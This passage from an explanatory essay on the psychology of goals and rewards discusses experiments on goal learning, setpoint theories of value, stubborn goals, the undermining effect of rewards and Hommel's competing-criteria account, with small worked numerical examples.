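Because more patterns also give people more chances to mix them up, the second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of images the same. Each block used eight figures that varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature identified every goal (for example, all filled figures were goals). In the others, people had to consider all three features. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough (p = 0.002), although nobody had told them to look for a rule.

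Participants also had to press a separate key to "collect" each goal image or point. Those who collected rewards more slowly in one condition than in another also tended to learn less well in the slower condition. This fits the idea that working out whether an outcome is good leaves less capacity for learning from it. It is only a correlation, and confusion about a condition could explain both effects. But confusion should also have made people slower to choose a key, and the time they took to choose had little or no relation to how well they learned.

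Two findings suggest that goals don't fully explain people's choices. In a further experiment, some images were the goal on one trial and the nongoal on another. People learned less well from these than from images whose labels stayed the same, even though both sets had the same number of images, shown equally often. A new goal evidently doesn't erase what an image meant before. The computer models that best described people's choices also included a value-free habit, so goals may determine what counts as a reward while some presses still just repeat earlier ones.

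### Where value comes from

The researchers in these experiments chose the goals, but in ordinary life nobody labels outcomes. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that theories of reinforcement learning usually take the reward as given. A video game awards points, but the world provides only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of a hug, and a person's brain has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

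Their answer builds on older theories of hunger and thirst. The body has a desired state, or setpoint, and anything that brings it closer to that state is rewarding:

reward = distance from the setpoint before − distance after

Suppose a woman's hunger is 1 and her thirst is 3, and the desired level of both is 0. Her straight-line distance from this setpoint is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and the reward from eating or drinking is the amount by which it reduces that distance. A glass of water that lowers her thirst to 2 reduces the distance to 2.24, a reward of 0.93. A snack that removes her hunger reduces it to 3, a reward of only 0.16. If her hunger were 3 and her thirst 1, the same water would give a reward of only 0.16. This offers an explanation for why outcome devaluation works and why the salt-deprived rats rushed to a lever they had avoided.

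Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form similar setpoints for money, status and careers. A student can decide to become a lawyer and then value whatever brings her closer to that, from a good exam result to a place at law school. If she tried to compare every possible future by its total reward, she would never finish. They also cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days, although they would earn more for their time by working longer on those days.

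Their own experiment is less decisive. People chose lions and elephants for an imaginary zoo that paid according to the animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned the same as two of each. People tended to choose the animal they had fewer of, and activity in a region at the front of the brain varied with how far each choice restored the balance. But someone who cared only about money would also have balanced the zoo. Juechems and Summerfield accept that converting both animals into money limits what the result can show.

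They also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as eating more dessert when full, and may repeat what was pleasant before. A larger problem is that their explanation becomes circular if people choose goals for the reward they expect and reward is progress towards a goal. Natural selection can supply the setpoints for water and warmth. They suggest that the wish to climb a mountain may come from friends and advertising, or from needing one goal as a means to another, but they admit that they don't know how people arrive at such goals.

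### Why people stick to a goal they have chosen

Choosing a goal changes what a person does next. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned this afterwards tended to keep the goal they had picked. They hadn't yet put any time or effort into it, so they weren't just trying to avoid wasting an investment.

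In laboratory tasks, this kind of persistence usually costs people money, but Holton and colleagues argue that it is useful elsewhere. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne doesn't have to reconsider every other dinner she passes in the shop. Sticking to the plan can also protect her from a temptation that she knows will be strong later. People tend to discount a delayed reward steeply at first and then more slowly, which a common formula describes as

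present value = value / (1 + delay in hours)

The rate at which value falls is only for illustration. Suppose a takeaway meal at seven in the evening is worth 6 to her when she gets it, and a home-cooked dinner at eight is worth 10. At nine in the morning, the takeaway is worth 6/11 = 0.55 and the dinner 10/12 = 0.83, so she plans to cook. When she passes the takeaway shop at seven, the meal there is worth 6 and the dinner 10/2 = 5. She would give up her plan if she chose again at that moment, but if having a plan keeps her from reconsidering, she goes home and cooks.

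Goals can also give people a reason to act when no other reward is nearby. A child may work hard to build a tower of blocks and then happily knock it over as soon as she finishes. She can't have valued the finished tower for long, but building it was worth the effort while it was her goal.

This kind of persistence differs from habit, although in both cases the person may carry on after something better has come along. When the usual means fails, a person pursuing a goal can look for another. If the nearest shop has run out of lasagne sheets, the cook may drive to one she has never visited, whereas habit would only take her to the usual shop. People also continue to check whether a chosen goal is worth pursuing. In an experiment by Holton and others, people working towards one goal became less and less responsive to improvements in the alternatives, but they still noticed when their own goal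 lost value, a change that would not affect a value-free habit.

### When a reward backfires

A reward can make people less interested in doing something they already enjoyed, which is the opposite of what simple reinforcement predicts. The psychologists Edward Deci and Mark Lepper and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this undermining effect.

Suppose drawing is worth 0.6 to a girl for its own sake, and a teacher starts giving her certificates that add another 0.4. A cached value for drawing rises from 0.6 towards 1. When the certificates stop, it falls back towards 0.6, but never below. The plain form of direct strengthening would leave her more inclined to draw than before, and so would a value-free habit if the certificates had made her draw more often. None of these three accounts explains why she might end up drawing less than a girl who never got a certificate.

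Her beliefs and goals could explain her loss of interest. She may conclude that drawing must be dull if people have to be rewarded for it. Or she may have come to draw for the certificate, so she has no reason to draw without one. To test this, researchers can promise a certificate to some children in advance and surprise others with the same certificate afterwards. Both groups get the same reward for the same act, so if only the children who expected it lose interest, the reward itself isn't enough to explain the loss.

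She might also draw less because she learns by comparing each reward with the recent average. Drawing without a certificate would then disappoint her at first, and she would draw less until she got used to it. A lasting drop would therefore be better evidence that her beliefs or goals had changed than a drop measured only on the first day.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have disagreed about how much rewards undermine interest, partly because the average depends on which rewards are included. If a promised payment reduced the time people later spent on a puzzle by four minutes, and praise increased it by four, pooling them equally would show no effect even though each reward had one. The choice of task also matters, because people can't lose interest in a task that bored them from the start. Certain rewards could therefore have a large effect even if the average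 effect is small, but anyone who argues this should say in advance which rewards they mean.

Rewards can also replace a goal without reducing how much someone does. A woman who walks for her health might buy a step counter and start pacing round her kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. She is still pursuing a goal, but it is now the step count rather than her health. Philosophers call it value capture when a simple measure replaces the richer aim it was meant to serve. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people are drawn to such measures because they are easy to keep in mind.

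### Are habits goals, and are goals single things?

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue that goals also drive habits. On a view like this, a woman who walks to the café without thinking is still going there to get something she wants. She no longer has to think about the goal for it to guide her, just as a driver needn't think about his destination at every turn.

This view fits the many everyday acts that people describe as both habitual and intended. It also gives researchers a reason to look for another goal when someone keeps working for an unwanted snack. But it does not easily explain why people make an old response when rushed, although they know and intend the new one, because the old response works against their current goal. A defender could say that it serves an earlier goal that is still active, but would need evidence of that goal apart from the mistake. Without that evidence,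 the explanation would be as empty as the "reinforcement" that Chomsky criticised.

*GOALIATH* takes almost the opposite approach. Hommel warns that the goal an observer sees may exist mainly in the observer's head, but he doesn't conclude, as Alexander did, that nothing is behind it. He points to evidence that people represent the results of their actions in advance. For example, brain areas that process faces become active before people make a movement that brings up a picture of a face. People also often correct a wrong key press at once, which would be hard to explain if they had no idea what should have happened.

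Hommel proposes that people store each action together with its effects, and that several criteria compete to select one of these actions. The criteria can come from hunger, a wish for company, an instruction or something that has just happened. His example is a woman who is torn between making a meal and going to the cinema with friends, and ends up inviting the friends to dinner. The table shows a simple version of this competition, with invented scores for how well each option meets each criterion.

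| Option | Reduces hunger | Provides company | Total if both matter equally | Total if company matters a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the cinema | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Invite friends to dinner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.88 |

When both criteria matter, she invites her friends. If she has had enough company for one day, she cooks alone. She doesn't need a single goal of "dinner with friends" before comparing options in either case. An observer who looks for one goal behind each act may therefore miscount her goals, even if he is right that what she wants affects what she does.

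Hommel also rejects the division between willed acts and habits. He thinks the same process selects both, and that psychologists call an act automatic mainly when it was selected by criteria other than the ones they asked for. A participant who glances at a distracting word may be satisfying her curiosity, which instructions can't switch off. Hommel's view could also explain mistakes under time pressure, if the symbol on the screen activates the old response before the new instruction has had its full effect.

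One weakness of the theory is that, with enough criteria and the freedom to adjust their strength, it could account for almost any choice after the fact. Hommel recognises a version of this problem in explanations based on needs, since saying that someone works hard because she has a strong need to achieve only renames the behaviour. The theory also doesn't explain why damage to one part of a rat's striatum removes habits while damage to another removes goal-directed control, unless its single process can be damaged in two quite different ways.

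### Goals that reward has taught

A behaviourist can accept much of this evidence and reply that people learned their goals through earlier rewards, even if those goals explain what they learn now. Children whose parents praise independence and good marks may grow up wanting to achieve. Participants who try to get a meaningless pattern may do so because teachers and parents have rewarded them for doing what they were asked.

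Holton and colleagues describe evidence that fits this reply. In one study, people tended to choose between goals by how rewarding each had been before, then planned flexibly how to reach the chosen one. Similarly, a cook might pick a recipe because the writer's other dishes turned out well, then work out which shops to visit for the ingredients. Past reward would explain her choice of dish but not her route to a shop she has never used.

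The reply also can't keep appealing to earlier rewards indefinitely. Praise can teach a child to want good marks only if she already likes praise, and if she learned to like praise, something else must have been rewarding before that. The chain has to end in things she valued without having learned to, such as food, warmth or perhaps the company of her parents. Milk is worth more to a hungry baby than to a full one, so even some of the earliest rewards depend partly on what the learner needs, though needing something is not yet the same as having it as a goal.
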